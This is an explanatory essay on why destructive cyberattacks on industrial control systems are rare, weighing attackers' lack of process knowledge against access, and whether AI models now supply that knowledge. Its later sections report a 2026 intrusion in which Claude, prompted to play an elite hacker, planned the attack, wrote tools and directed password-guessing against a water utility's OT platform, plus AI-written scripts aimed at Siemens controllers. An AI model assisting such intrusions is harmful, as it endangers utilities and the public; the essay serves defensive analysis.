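# Process knowledge and access as barriers to destructive cyberattacks on industrial control systems

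## Industrial control systems and what it takes to damage a plant

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, controllers and networks that run a physical process, such as a power grid or a chemical plant. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as distinct from office information technology (IT). Because these systems open valves and trip circuit breakers, an intruder who reaches them can in principle do physical harm. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) observes that people feared such attacks before the malware to carry them out existed.

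Very few attacks on industrial control systems have caused lasting damage. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 after it sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. In Ukraine, attackers cut power to roughly 230,000 customers on 23 December 2015, according to the programme of the *SANS European ICS Security Summit* (2016). A second attack a year later caused a short blackout in Kyiv. In 2017, the Triton malware struck the safety controllers of a Saudi oil and gas plant, causing an unplanned shutdown but no lasting damage.

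Explanations differ for why so few destructive attacks are on record. One is that few attackers have the engineering knowledge to turn a break-in into damage. If so, AI models that supply this knowledge could make such attacks more common. Another is that expertise has always mattered less than how exposed plants are and whether anyone who can reach them wants to damage them. Weighing these views requires some understanding of how a plant works and what an attacker who has reached its controls must still do to damage it.

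### The control loop

The basic unit of industrial control is the loop. In a town's water tank, for example, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares it with the set point, the level the operators want, and switches on a pump if the water is too low. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. As the water rises, the sensor sends a new reading and the cycle repeats. In industry, such cycles take from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute.

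The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps, motors or breakers. One PLC may handle hundreds of sensors and actuators. Staff monitor the process on an operator display, where they can also change the set point. Engineers write the controller's program on a separate engineering workstation. Many plants also keep a data historian, a database of past readings and commands.

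Larger plants link these loops so that the output of one determines the set point of another, which means a disturbance in one place can spread. The controller's only information about the tank is the sensor reading, and an operator in a distant control room may have only the display, so a false reading can mislead both.

### From the office network to the controller

Engineers usually picture a plant's computers as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. Sensors and actuators are at the bottom, with the controllers just above them. The operator displays and the systems that supervise the whole plant come next, and the business network, with its email and accounts, is at the top. A buffer network, which security engineers call a demilitarised zone, should separate the business network from the plant. NIST advises setting firewalls to pass traffic only between neighbouring levels, so that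 an office computer can never address a controller directly. Some plants also install a gateway whose hardware passes data in only one direction.

Plants keep IT and OT apart partly because the two need different maintenance. An office computer lasts three to five years, and its owner can restart it at any time. A controller may stay in service for 10 to 15 years, and the plant has to plan any outage days or weeks ahead. Routine IT maintenance can be harmful in a plant. Cardenas (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, mentions a power plant that shut down because a computer rebooted after a software update.

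The other part is security. Office staff open attachments and browse the web, so intruders get into office networks fairly often. If the plant is properly separated, they still have several layers to cross, and defenders have a chance to notice them at each one. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, argue that well-designed industrial networks are easier to defend than office ones. They add that connecting a control system directly to the internet removes much of this advantage.

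The separation between control systems and business networks has eroded. Early control systems stood alone and used their makers' own protocols, but plants have since adopted ordinary computers and networks and given staff and suppliers remote access. Assante and Lee point out that business networks also hold a lot of information about a plant's engineering and operations, which an intruder can read without reaching a controller.

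### Why commanding a controller is different from causing damage

Suppose an intruder takes over the operator display at the water tank and leaves the pump running. The tank is large, so the level climbs slowly, and someone may notice and switch the pump off by hand. If nobody does, the tank overflows.

Something close to this happened in Texas in January 2024. A pro-Russian group called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn claimed responsibility for overflowing tanks in the towns of Abernathy and Muleshoe and posted video of the operator displays being manipulated, according to a US Treasury statement quoted by The Record. The Treasury later sanctioned two alleged members (CNN, 2024). Security specialist Dale Peterson, who thinks the Muleshoe spill got too much attention, puts it at a couple of residential swimming pools of water (*Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation*, 2026). The group also gained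 temporary control of a US energy company's supervisory system, and Security Affairs attributes the lack of major damage to the group's limited hacking skills. That may be right about the energy company, but at the tanks the process also limited the harm, because an overflowing tank mostly just wastes water.

Other processes are easier to damage, so engineers give pipes and motors a margin above normal working conditions that lets them withstand brief excursions. They also protect the process with a series of layers, which Cardenas describes. Ordinary controls and alarms come first, followed by critical alarms that call for an operator to step in. If the operator fails, a safety instrumented system, with its own separate controllers and sensors, should shut down a process that has become dangerous. Next come physical devices such as relief valves, then dikes to contain a spill, and finally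 the emergency plans of the plant and the surrounding community.

Power grids have similar protections. A generator disconnects if the grid's frequency moves too far from normal, and relays disconnect a line that carries too much current. Operators also run the grid so that it keeps working if it loses any one component.

Some of these protections contain no computer. A mechanical relief valve opens in response to the pressure beneath it, whatever the display shows, and Cary and Cebul note that such devices limit the damage a cyberattack can do. Digital protections are easier to interfere with. Cardenas warns that their designers generally assumed failures would be independent and accidental, whereas an attacker may know about a protection and try to defeat it.

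A destructive attack therefore has to do two things at once, which Cary and Cebul describe as manipulating the process and preventing the defenders from responding in time to stop it. Controlling a pump or a breaker is a first step toward manipulating the process.

### A scale of effects

News reports tend to put all of these outcomes under the heading of attacks on infrastructure. A rough scale keeps them apart.

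| Effect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | An upset that staff correct in the course of ordinary work, with little or no loss of service | The Muleshoe overflow |
| Disruption | Temporary loss of service or control that ends when operators restore the system | The Ukrainian power cut of 2015 |
| Destruction | Lasting physical damage to equipment, or harm to people or surroundings | The centrifuges at Natanz |

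Some cases are hard to place on this scale. In December 2025 attackers erased the software of control devices at more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites. Some of the devices may have been beyond repair, but the power stayed on, and Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) class the episode as a near miss in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*. It belongs at the upper end of disruption because the generating machinery was not damaged. According to the US Justice Department, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn attacked a meat-processing plant in Los Angeles in November 2024, spoiling thousands of pounds of meat and causing an ammonia leak inside the building. This event was smaller but ranks higher, as minor destruction, because a toxic leak counts as harm to surroundings.

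The scale sorts effects by kind and leaves out their size. For size there is the OT Incident Impact Score, which Peterson helped to launch in 2026 for the benefit of journalists, officials and the general public. Volunteers from the industry rate an incident from 1 to 10 on severity, on reach and on duration, and the score is the product of the three divided by 100:

Score = (severity × reach × duration) / 100

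The maximum score is 10, and an incident must rate highly on all three counts to approach it. Peterson scores the 2015 Ukrainian attack at 2.9, Muleshoe at 0.0, and the Colonial Pipeline case, in which ransomware led a US fuel pipeline operator to halt deliveries in 2021, at 3.9. An attack that wrecked one isolated plant could rate 10 for severity, 10 for duration and 1 for reach, and would score only 1.0. The score therefore indicates how much society suffers, but it is a poor guide to how hard the attack was, and Peterson does not offer it to specialists.

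Counts of cyberattacks with physical consequences mainly measure disruption rather than destruction, and much of that disruption required no knowledge of the process. Ginter and colleagues, whose report comes partly from a company that sells industrial security hardware, counted 57 such attacks in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Ransomware gangs carried out most of them, and "physical consequences" includes any halt in production. Historically, only about 30 per cent of the stoppages in their data came from an attack on the control equipment itself. In about as many cases the owners shut down as a precaution, and in a similar share the plant depended on an office system that had failed. Most of the rest were supply-chain effects.

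### The two-stage model

The usual description of a more ambitious attack comes from Assante and Lee. They adapted the "kill chain", a military term for the steps of an attack that analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin had applied to computer intrusions in 2011. Assante and Lee thought one chain was too short for industrial targets, so they divided the attack into two stages.

The first stage is much like espionage. The attackers study the target, get into a network, establish lasting access and collect information about the plant and its controls. They may get in through a supplier instead of the plant's owner. The stage is complete once they have compromised the control system's security and can move on to an attack. They can skip this stage if the plant has left its controllers open to the internet.

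In the second stage, the attackers use what they have learned to build an attack for one specific installation, test it on similar or identical equipment, and then deliver it. Since they normally build and test on their own premises with stolen data, the plant's defenders have little chance of noticing, and a long time may pass between the intrusion and the attack. Assante and Lee suggest that governments might detect unusual purchases of industrial equipment.

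Many campaigns never get to the second stage. Havex, a spying malware program, gathered data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years, and as of 2015 Assante and Lee knew of no attack that had followed. They note that many attackers value the information more than sabotage. Even spying risks accidents, though. According to Cary and Cebul, a copy of Havex reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown at a plant in 2014.

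The model has limits. Assante and Lee illustrated it with only two cases, Havex and Stuxnet, and acknowledged that forensic evidence from industrial intrusions is sparse. They wrote it for defenders, to show where a campaign could be caught. Most importantly, the claim that an attacker needs both stages applies to attacks with a significant and predictable effect on the process or its equipment. Assante and Lee regard disabling a control system as much easier than manipulating a process in a planned way.

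### What an attacker needs

An attacker who wants to cause lasting damage has six kinds of needs. The first two together make up process knowledge, which is an understanding of how a particular plant behaves and therefore what would harm it.

- General engineering knowledge is an understanding of how a type of equipment or process works and how it fails. It is much the same for every plant of a given kind, and engineers learn it from textbooks and on the job.
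- Knowledge of the particular site covers the equipment installed there, how it is connected, and which safeguards protect it. Cary and Cebul point out that two factories making the same product by the same method can have vastly different control systems.
- Access is the ability to reach and command the relevant equipment, whether over a network, through a supplier or through an insider.
- Tools are the software that carries out the attack. The variety of industrial equipment makes them hard to reuse, although ten companies held 67 per cent of the factory automation market in 2019, so experience with one maker's devices may help elsewhere.
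- Testing shows whether the attack will work as intended. For serious effects the attackers may have to buy the same industrial hardware as the plant.
- Timing means acting when the process is in a state that allows harm, and keeping access until that moment comes. In past operations attackers have stayed inside a target for as long as seven months before striking.

How much process knowledge and access an attacker needs depends on the intended effect. Overflowing a water tank takes access and very little else. A ransomware gang can stop a factory without knowing what it makes. Attackers need both access and detailed process knowledge to reliably break specific machinery in a plant whose operators and safety systems are working to prevent it.

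## The view that engineering knowledge is the scarce ingredient

On this view, breaking into a plant's network is easier than knowing how to damage the plant. Skilled intruders are plentiful, and criminals sell network access and ready-made malware to people who lack the skill. Knowledge of how a compressor or a turbine fails is harder to come by, because people mostly learn it by working with the equipment. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, a trade-press commentary on recent attacks, states the view most plainly. It argues that sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but that attackers don't understand which commands will wreck the machinery. It calls this knowledge "the scarce ingredient" and says that the wish to destroy a plant is common, but learning how to do it takes years in an industry.

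If attackers mainly lack engineering knowledge, most of those who reach a control system should achieve little, and the few who do real damage should be those who understood the process it controls. Any new source of that knowledge would then remove the main obstacle.

### What an attacker has to learn

Much of the research behind this view goes back to 2017, when Green, Krotofil and Abbasi asked in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* why people described attacks on industrial control systems as both easy and impossible. Their answer, much like Assante and Lee's, was that the difficulty depends on the attacker's aim. An unskilled attacker may well disrupt something, but they found it "hard to believe" that someone with limited resources and public tools could manipulate a process in a planned way without being noticed. That would take what they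 called process comprehension, which is essentially process knowledge.

To show what this involves, the researchers worked through two man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker sits between two devices and can read or alter what they send each other. They used a small testbed with the kinds of equipment that real utilities use: controllers, a local operator display, a remote monitoring station and a data historian. Many industrial devices neither encrypt their messages nor check who sent them, so specialists generally consider it easy to get between two devices, and the difficulty is in knowing what to change.

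Every measurement and command in a control system has its own address, which engineers call a point. Network traffic may show that the value at a point has changed without showing whether the point stands for a valve, a water level or an alarm, let alone what would happen if the value were different. Engineers often give points readable names, but a name stored in one device may be missing from another. Green and colleagues examined the controller's program, the settings of the operator display and the historian, and found that no single device held all the information needed to identify the points. A controller program without names or comments was extremely difficult to analyse alone. They rank matching the points to the physical process among the most time-consuming parts of the work.

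The attacker also has to keep the operators from responding. Unless the damage is instantaneous, the attacker must mislead them before starting, which in the testbed required falsifying what both the local display and the remote station showed. The attacker must therefore also know how the process looks to the operators.

This evidence shows what kind of information a planned attack requires, but not how scarce that information is. Green and colleagues were specialists working on a testbed they knew, and their demonstration did not compare experts with novices. They judged in 2017 that the necessary knowledge was hard to find in public sources and usually came from hands-on work in real facilities. However, a real plant is much larger than their testbed, so the task there should be harder.

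Most of what they describe is also knowledge of one site, whereas Help Net Security refers to general engineering knowledge, such as how refrigeration works. An attacker learns about a site largely by getting into it, so a shortage of site knowledge is partly a shortage of access.

### Knowledge as the cost of an attack

*A Methodology to Measure the “Cost” of CPS Attacks* (Rosso, Allodi and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure how much of this knowledge real attackers had needed. In CPS, or cyber-physical systems, computers control physical processes. The term covers building automation, such as heating and access control, as well as industrial plants. “Cost” here means the knowledge and skill specific to such systems that an attacker needs beyond ordinary hacking ability. The paper leaves out ordinary hacking ability because attackers can buy it.

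They divided each attack into 12 kinds of step, from getting in to causing the final impact, following a standard catalogue of attack methods called MITRE ATT&CK. A step scores −1 if it takes no special knowledge and 0 if it takes knowledge of the equipment or of the process in general. It scores +1 if the attacker has to understand how this particular control system acts on this particular process. The cost of the whole attack is the highest score of any step:

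Cost = max(score₁, score₂, …, score₁₂)

One demanding step is therefore enough to make an attack costly, however easy the rest may be.

The study drew 153 incidents from two public databases, and 25 of them, from 2010 to 2020, met its criteria. An incident qualified only if the attackers themselves caused a physical effect, which excluded cases where the owners shut down as a precaution. Fifteen of the 25 were industrial, including six in the electricity sector, and ten involved building automation.

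| Most specialised knowledge in any step | Incidents |
|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary hacking | 9 |
| Knowledge of the equipment or of the process in general | 12 |
| Understanding of how the particular site's controls act on its process | 4 |

The scores for individual steps fit the view well. Attackers needed almost no special knowledge to get in and gain privileges, but they needed it later to interpret the data they had collected, stop safeguards from responding and interfere with the process. The most demanding cases included attacks on Ukraine's power grid, where the attackers knew what physical result each operation would have.

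The nine cases in the top row fit less well, and Rosso and colleagues note that they partly depart from Green and colleagues' argument. But the 2017 argument was about planned, concealed manipulation, whereas the 2024 study counted any physical effect, including the effects of knocking a building's controllers offline. Because the 2024 study does not separate destruction from disruption, it cannot show that anyone caused lasting damage to a well-protected plant without special knowledge.

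Rosso and colleagues also rated each target on eight features, including network protection, process complexity and safety monitoring, and averaged the ratings. The correlation between this average and the cost of the attack was 0.48, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Device protection had a correlation of 0.54 with cost, and process complexity 0.44. The correlation for the rarity of the equipment was only 0.15, although it was 0.71 in the step where attackers collect data. Attacks on electricity systems needed significantly more knowledge than attacks on buildings. The difference between industrial targets overall and buildings was not statistically significant, which may reflect the size of the sample. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 29 incidents for an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a large effect, and 25 gave them about 75 per cent.

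These correlations may arise because complex and well-protected targets demand more knowledge, or because governments that employ good engineers prefer such targets. Rosso and colleagues do not claim to know which. One researcher assigned the cost scores, and a colleague rated five incidents as a check. The scores also count whatever the attackers knew by the end, even if they could have managed with less.

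The sample's most serious gap for the scarcity view is that it includes only successful attacks. It would omit an intruder who reached a controller, failed to understand it and gave up, and such cases would be the best evidence that a lack of engineering knowledge stops attacks.

### The attacks of 2026

Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, does describe some failures in its survey *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026). The survey summarises roughly forty pieces of published research, most of them about phishing, spying and ransomware that never touched machinery. The team writes that many of the attempts on industrial control systems look "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Two attacks aimed at Israel stand at opposite ends of the range.

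A cyberattack hit a large food producer in May 2026. According to NPR's *A new cold war* (2026), by Jenna McLaughlin, the office printers began printing threatening messages, and staff found malicious code meant to wipe the company's data. Then an engineer smelled smoke from the industrial freezers and found broken compressors and spoiled food. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports that refrigeration engineers expected a mechanical fault but found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers and locked the engineers out. Production stopped for more than a week. The replacement compressors did not match the old ones, so the engineers had to rework much of the system. Profero, the security company that handled the response, blames a group called Cyber Isnaad Front and says that the Iranian state directs it.

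The attack was destructive by any definition, and Kaspersky ICS CERT credits the attackers with a considerable understanding of how modern refrigeration systems work and where their safeguards are weak. This is a reasonable inference from what they did, because they altered the safety limits as well as the operating settings, and random tampering would be less likely to change both in a useful combination. It is not known how they got this knowledge. They might have had a refrigeration engineer or learned from earlier victims.

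ZionSiphon, by contrast, is malware written to sabotage Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The security company Darktrace found that it checks whether it is in Israel before acting, and that a mistake in this check makes it delete itself. DomainTools Investigations' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) confirms the mistake and raises the possibility that the malware was partly a psychological operation. The sabotage functions were also unfinished, although the part that copied the malware to USB drives worked.

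The evidence does not fully support Help Net Security's conclusion that knowledge of the machinery accounts for the whole difference between the two outcomes. An ordinary programming mistake stopped ZionSiphon, and a water engineer would have been no better placed than anyone else to catch it. The unfinished sabotage functions are better evidence for the view, since the developers completed the conventional part of the malware but not the industrial part. Still, they may have run out of time or interest, and if they mainly wanted to frighten people, they had no need to finish. The two cases also differ in access. The attackers at the food plant were inside and commanding the controllers, whereas nobody has shown that ZionSiphon ever reached a water plant.

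The most knowledgeable attackers in this survey developed a program called fast16, whose core components researchers at SentinelLabs traced to 2005, at least five years before the discovery of Stuxnet. It spread through office networks and introduced small errors into the results of engineering simulation software, but did not touch industrial equipment. Researchers at Symantec found that it interfered with simulations of explosions and compression only under conditions corresponding to those in a nuclear weapon, so that weapons designers would get false results and see no sign of tampering. Its developers must have known a great deal about nuclear weapons physics, which very few people do. Kaspersky ICS CERT believes that someone used fast16, because its developers kept adding support for other versions of the simulation software, but there is no public account of what it achieved. The case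 supports the view that engineering knowledge is the scarce ingredient for sabotage this precise, but few attackers need anything like that precision.

Later in 2026, attackers did a great deal of harm with much less knowledge. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) describes how intruders changed the temperature and defrosting settings of supermarket refrigerators, first in France in October and then in about a dozen other European countries in November. In France, McLaughlin reports, the retailers counted 150 to 200 Intermarché stores and nearly 100 Coopérative U outlets among the targets. The reported losses were spoiled food and lost business rather than wrecked machinery. An attacker with access to the controls can cause such losses knowing only that food spoils when it gets warm.

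The wave also suggests that scarce knowledge may not stay scarce. Gilad (2026), in *The Cyberattack on Supermarkets in Europe Actually Began in Israel*, published in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, cites researchers who think that the attacks in Israel may have been among the first of their kind and may have influenced those in Europe. French authorities blame Iran's Revolutionary Guards, so the same people may have reused what they had learned. Either way, many shops use similar refrigeration controls, so attackers can use what they learn from one victim against hundreds of others. Refineries and chemical plants offer less scope for this because each has its own design.

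### Two broader arguments

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer gives a more general reason why cyber sabotage disappoints. He argues that attackers must trade off speed (how quickly they can prepare and carry out an operation), intensity (how much harm it does) and control (how far they can determine what happens), because they work through someone else's system, which they have to study in secret and never fully command. Hurrying means they learn less about the system and are more likely to fail or be discovered, while aiming for greater harm raises the risk of unwanted side effects. Maschmeyer examined five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that the trilemma had limited the strategic value of all of them. The obvious example of intensity without control is NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread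 from Ukraine around the world in 2017.

The trilemma partly supports the scarcity view, since unfamiliarity with the target is a large part of what makes operations slow and unpredictable. But the need for secrecy and the chance of discovery also contribute, and even an attacker who understood the plant perfectly would face both. Maschmeyer is also explaining why operations are of limited use to states that want particular political results. Someone content to spoil food in whichever shops are reachable can move quickly by giving up a good deal of control and of intensity at any one site.

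In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an AI model's output is harmful depends largely on the setting in which someone uses it, which the model often lacks information about. The same persuasive email, for example, can be used for marketing or fraud. They conclude that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model.

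Applied to industrial plants, this argument means that an explanation of why compressors fail is useful to a maintenance engineer and dangerous only if the person who has it can also command the compressors. This gives the scarcity view little support, because the argument is compatible with engineering knowledge being scarce but does not imply that it is. The argument draws attention to access and the plant's own protections. However, if an attacker already had access and lacked only the explanation, the same reasoning would imply that the explanation matters a great deal.

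### From rarity to difficulty

Supporters of the scarcity view lean heavily on the fact that destructive attacks are rare. Help Net Security gives the shortage of engineering knowledge as the reason that attacks have stayed rare while the wish to carry them out has not. But the number of successes depends on two things:

Successful attacks = attempts × share of attempts that succeed

The number of successful attacks can't show how difficult destruction is without a count of serious attempts, and nobody has a good one. Suppose that attackers wrecked equipment at ten plants over some period. Destruction would be very difficult if a thousand groups had tried, but fairly easy if only twelve had.

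Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity* (2026) lists 163 incidents that victims publicly confirmed in the second quarter of 2026, some of which had happened earlier. It describes five as attacks on control systems, and none of the five is known to have caused lasting damage. Ransomware hit a water plant in North Dakota, but the plant kept supplying water. A student in Taiwan halted four trains for 48 minutes with a false radio alarm. Intruders changed the fuel levels displayed at American petrol stations, and others altered equipment settings at waterworks in five Polish towns. An attempt in 2025 to disrupt a thermal power plant in Sweden failed, and the minister for civil defence credited the plant's built-in protection.

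It is not clear that any of these people were trying to wreck machinery, so the fact that they did not is weak evidence that it is hard. The Swedish attackers came closest to a serious attempt, and officials attribute their failure to the defences they met rather than to ignorance. Better knowledge might still have helped them get past those defences.

Serious attempts are probably few. Rosso and colleagues cite Allodi and Etalle, who concluded that criminals after money often have no incentive to go on from a plant's network to its physical process. They also cite Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, who found that as of 2020 nobody in the criminal markets was offering attacks on physical systems as a service, and who attributed this to high development costs and unclear demand.

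A small number of attempts could mean that engineering knowledge is scarce or that few people want to destroy plants. These explanations are hard to separate because someone who expects an attack to take months of engineering may never begin, and so would not appear in any count of attempts. The count of successes is also unreliable. It took about two decades for fast16 to come to light, and some successful sabotage may still be mistaken for ordinary malfunctions.

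Better evidence would come from attackers who had both access and a clear wish to do harm, because their success would depend on what they knew. The attackers who did the damage at the food plant fit this description, and they seem to have known what they were doing. The supermarket attacks also fit, but they count against the view, because attackers who targeted simple equipment in large numbers succeeded at hundreds of sites within weeks. A shortage of engineering knowledge therefore plausibly limits attempts to break well-protected machinery, but it does little to protect a process that anyone can spoil by changing a temperature.

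## The view that AI supplies what attackers lacked

Many security specialists accept that attackers' lack of industrial expertise once protected plants, but think this protection is weakening. An intruder who doesn't know what a piece of equipment does can now ask a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on vast amounts of text, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. If these specialists are right, attacks on machinery could become more common without more attackers training as engineers.

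### The argument for uplift

Uplift is the improvement in what an attacker can achieve by using an AI model. The argument for uplift is that models are trained on a great deal of engineering text, so they can explain how a pumping station or a cold store works to someone who has never been inside one. They can also find the relevant facts in a manufacturer's manuals in minutes. Given a list of the computers on a network, a model can identify the ones connected with industrial equipment. It can also write the intruder's tools and correct them within hours when they fail. If each of these claims holds, the attacker needs less expertise at every stage.

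The trade journalist Kyle Alspach reports several versions of this argument in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026). Harry Thomas of the OT security company Frenos thinks AI gives hackers knowledge that they might once have had to learn from an engineer. Samuel Linares of the consultancy Accenture makes the stronger claim that someone who knows nothing about OT can use the new models as a guide to doing "very dangerous things".

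Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says attackers once had little reason to study an industrial system that exists in only a dozen copies worldwide, because the work would be useless anywhere else. Studying one now takes, he says, "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". He is unlikely to mean those figures literally. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which researchers needed far more time and money and ended by disabling the controller. Rarity may also have protected plants less than Wieczorek assumes, since Rosso and colleagues found only a weak link overall between rare equipment and the knowledge an attack required.

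Doc McConnell, a former US government cybersecurity official now at the device security company Finite State, expects a different kind of uplift. He points out that most attacks on OT have needed nothing particularly novel, and thinks AI will mainly let attackers carry out more ordinary attacks, and faster. On his account, a plant could suffer more attacks even if the attackers understood it no better.

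All four men work for companies that sell security products or services. Wieczorek, for instance, went on to recommend AI-built defences for the same rare equipment. Their opinions deserve some weight because people in their position see many industrial networks, but they offer professional judgement rather than measurements, and their employers gain if customers share their concern.

### The intrusion at Monterrey

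The main evidence for this view comes from a January 2026 intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico. The intrusion was part of a larger campaign against Mexican government bodies, which the Israeli startup Gambit Security disclosed in February. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker wrote prompts in Spanish telling Claude to act as an elite hacker. Live Science reports that the campaign hit nine government agencies and that the stolen data included records on 195 million identities.

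Gambit asked Dragos, an American industrial security company, to help analyse the intrusion at the water utility. Dragos examined more than 350 artefacts, mostly malicious scripts written by AI, and published its findings in May. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude answered the attacker's prompts, planned the intrusion, and wrote and ran the tools, while GPT processed the data that the attacker collected and turned it into structured reports in Spanish. The models' roles may have been less clearly divided across the wider campaign. In Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, a Gambit executive credits ChatGPT with thousands of reports that identified which internal targets to attack next.

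Claude wrote the largest of the tools, a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, and kept revising it as the attacker reported what had and hadn't worked. The program relied on publicly known methods of attacking office networks. Dragos was struck mainly by the speed, and estimates that Claude did in hours what would traditionally have taken days or weeks.

The attacker had already broken into the utility's business network when they told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running a platform that passes data between the plant's OT and its business systems and lets staff monitor and control equipment. The attacker had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems or told it anything about them. Claude still recognised what the platform was, rated it a valuable target because of its connection with critical infrastructure, and looked for a way in.

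A single password protected the platform. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, made lists of likely passwords and directed two rounds of automated login attempts. All the attempts failed, and the attacker turned to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had breached the OT environment or could see any of the plant's operations.

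Dragos concludes that attackers need less skill and knowledge of OT as models get better at interpreting it. In this case, the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied the context. Dragos also concludes that the models added no new ICS capability and that the intrusion depended on familiar weaknesses in office networks. These conclusions are compatible because the help came before any contact with the process. Claude's knowledge got the attacker as far as a login page, and no step required knowing how the utility's pumps work or what would damage them.

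It is hard to say how much Claude added to what the attacker could already do. Dragos infers the attacker's ignorance from the material left behind, and there was no comparable attacker working without AI. An experienced hacker who came across an unfamiliar product on a server could have looked up its name. Dragos says such mapping takes "considerably longer" by hand but doesn't give a figure. Claude probably saved the attacker time and may have drawn their attention to a system they would otherwise have ignored.

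That second possibility matters more than it might seem. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* argues that far more attackers target IT than OT, and that AI will steer some of them from one to the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 intruders a year get into utilities' business networks, that 1 per cent of them go on to try the controls, and that 5 per cent of those do some harm:

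1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5 harmful attacks a year

If AI makes 10 per cent of them try, and the newcomers are so inept that the success rate drops to 1 per cent, the result is still twice as high:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 1 harmful attack a year

AI could therefore increase the harm without making any attacker good at industrial sabotage. But this depends on intruders wanting to follow the model's suggestion, and the intruder at Monterrey gave up after two rounds of failed logins.

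WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, likewise concludes in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that AI is widening the pool of attackers who can target OT, though it adds that attacks using AI are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated. WaterISAC has no product to promote, but its bulletin relies on Dragos's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

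The two companies that investigated the case have commercial interests in it. Gambit had announced $61 million of funding the week before its disclosure, and Dragos sells software for monitoring industrial networks. On a promotional page, Dragos calls Monterrey "the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment". That overstates the incident, in which attempts to log in at the edge of the OT environment failed. Dragos is more restrained in its technical account, where it warns against hype about autonomous AI and says that investigators aren't seeing attackers with that level of capability.

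Later reports have not changed this account much. Anthropic said it had disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has since discussed the Mexican campaign alongside activity from June 2026 in which attackers also used several models to solve technical problems as they arose. The Monterrey attacker remains unidentified, and no later finding shows that they entered the utility's control system.

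### AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) gave this view official support in a warning titled *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. In this case the attackers interacted directly with controllers rather than with a platform on a business network. The agencies say the threat is "not a theoretical risk", but the activity they have observed is much less serious than the damage they warn of.

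| Status | What the agencies describe |
|---|---|
| Observed | Attackers searching for exposed controllers at US sites, using AI to write scripts disguised as monitoring software, and reading and changing data in controllers |
| Judged likely | Long-term reconnaissance, meant to develop the attackers' abilities and prepare for later disruption |
| Possible | Interrupted production, safety incidents and damaged equipment |

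Changing data in a working controller goes beyond reconnaissance, because a careless change could disrupt the process. The agencies don't report any such disruption. They think the attackers may have been gathering information, testing what they could do, or preparing for a later operation. The targets included controllers used for safety functions, and the most affected sectors included energy, water, chemicals and food.

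The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing" the skill and time needed to develop working tools against industrial systems, but they do not give a figure for either. The skill is mainly programming, and the attackers needed less of it because they built on free automation software and publicly known weaknesses. If Help Net Security is right that sending commands to a controller was never the hard part, AI has simplified a step that was already easy. That still lets more people take the step, and the agencies add that attackers are using what they read from the controllers to understand the sites they have reached.

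Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, takes the warning as proof that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). He calls the observed activity the first half of an operation and says the second half takes little effort once the first is done. Assante and Lee's two-stage model implies nearly the opposite, because it places building and testing a physical attack in the second stage. Proctor may be right about an attacker who only wants to stop a controller working, but planned damage to the machinery still requires everything Green and colleagues described.

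At least one vendor saw access, rather than AI, as the main lesson of the warning. Benny Czarny, founder of the security company OPSWAT, agreed that the barrier was falling but told Infosecurity Magazine that the answer was to stop giving attackers a path to the critical system (*ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026).

The agencies did not attribute the activity to anyone. In July they had warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting controllers from several makers, including Siemens, but they did not say that those hackers were responsible for the activity. Two months after the August warning, *Siemens S7 PLC Advisory AA26-231A*, from the security firm Ampyx Cyber, still described the activity as probing, and no damage from it was publicly known.

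### The forecast of 2020

Cary and Cebul wrote about AI in attacks on industrial systems for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, before chatbots were in wide use. They expected machine learning to make good attackers better but not to help weak ones.

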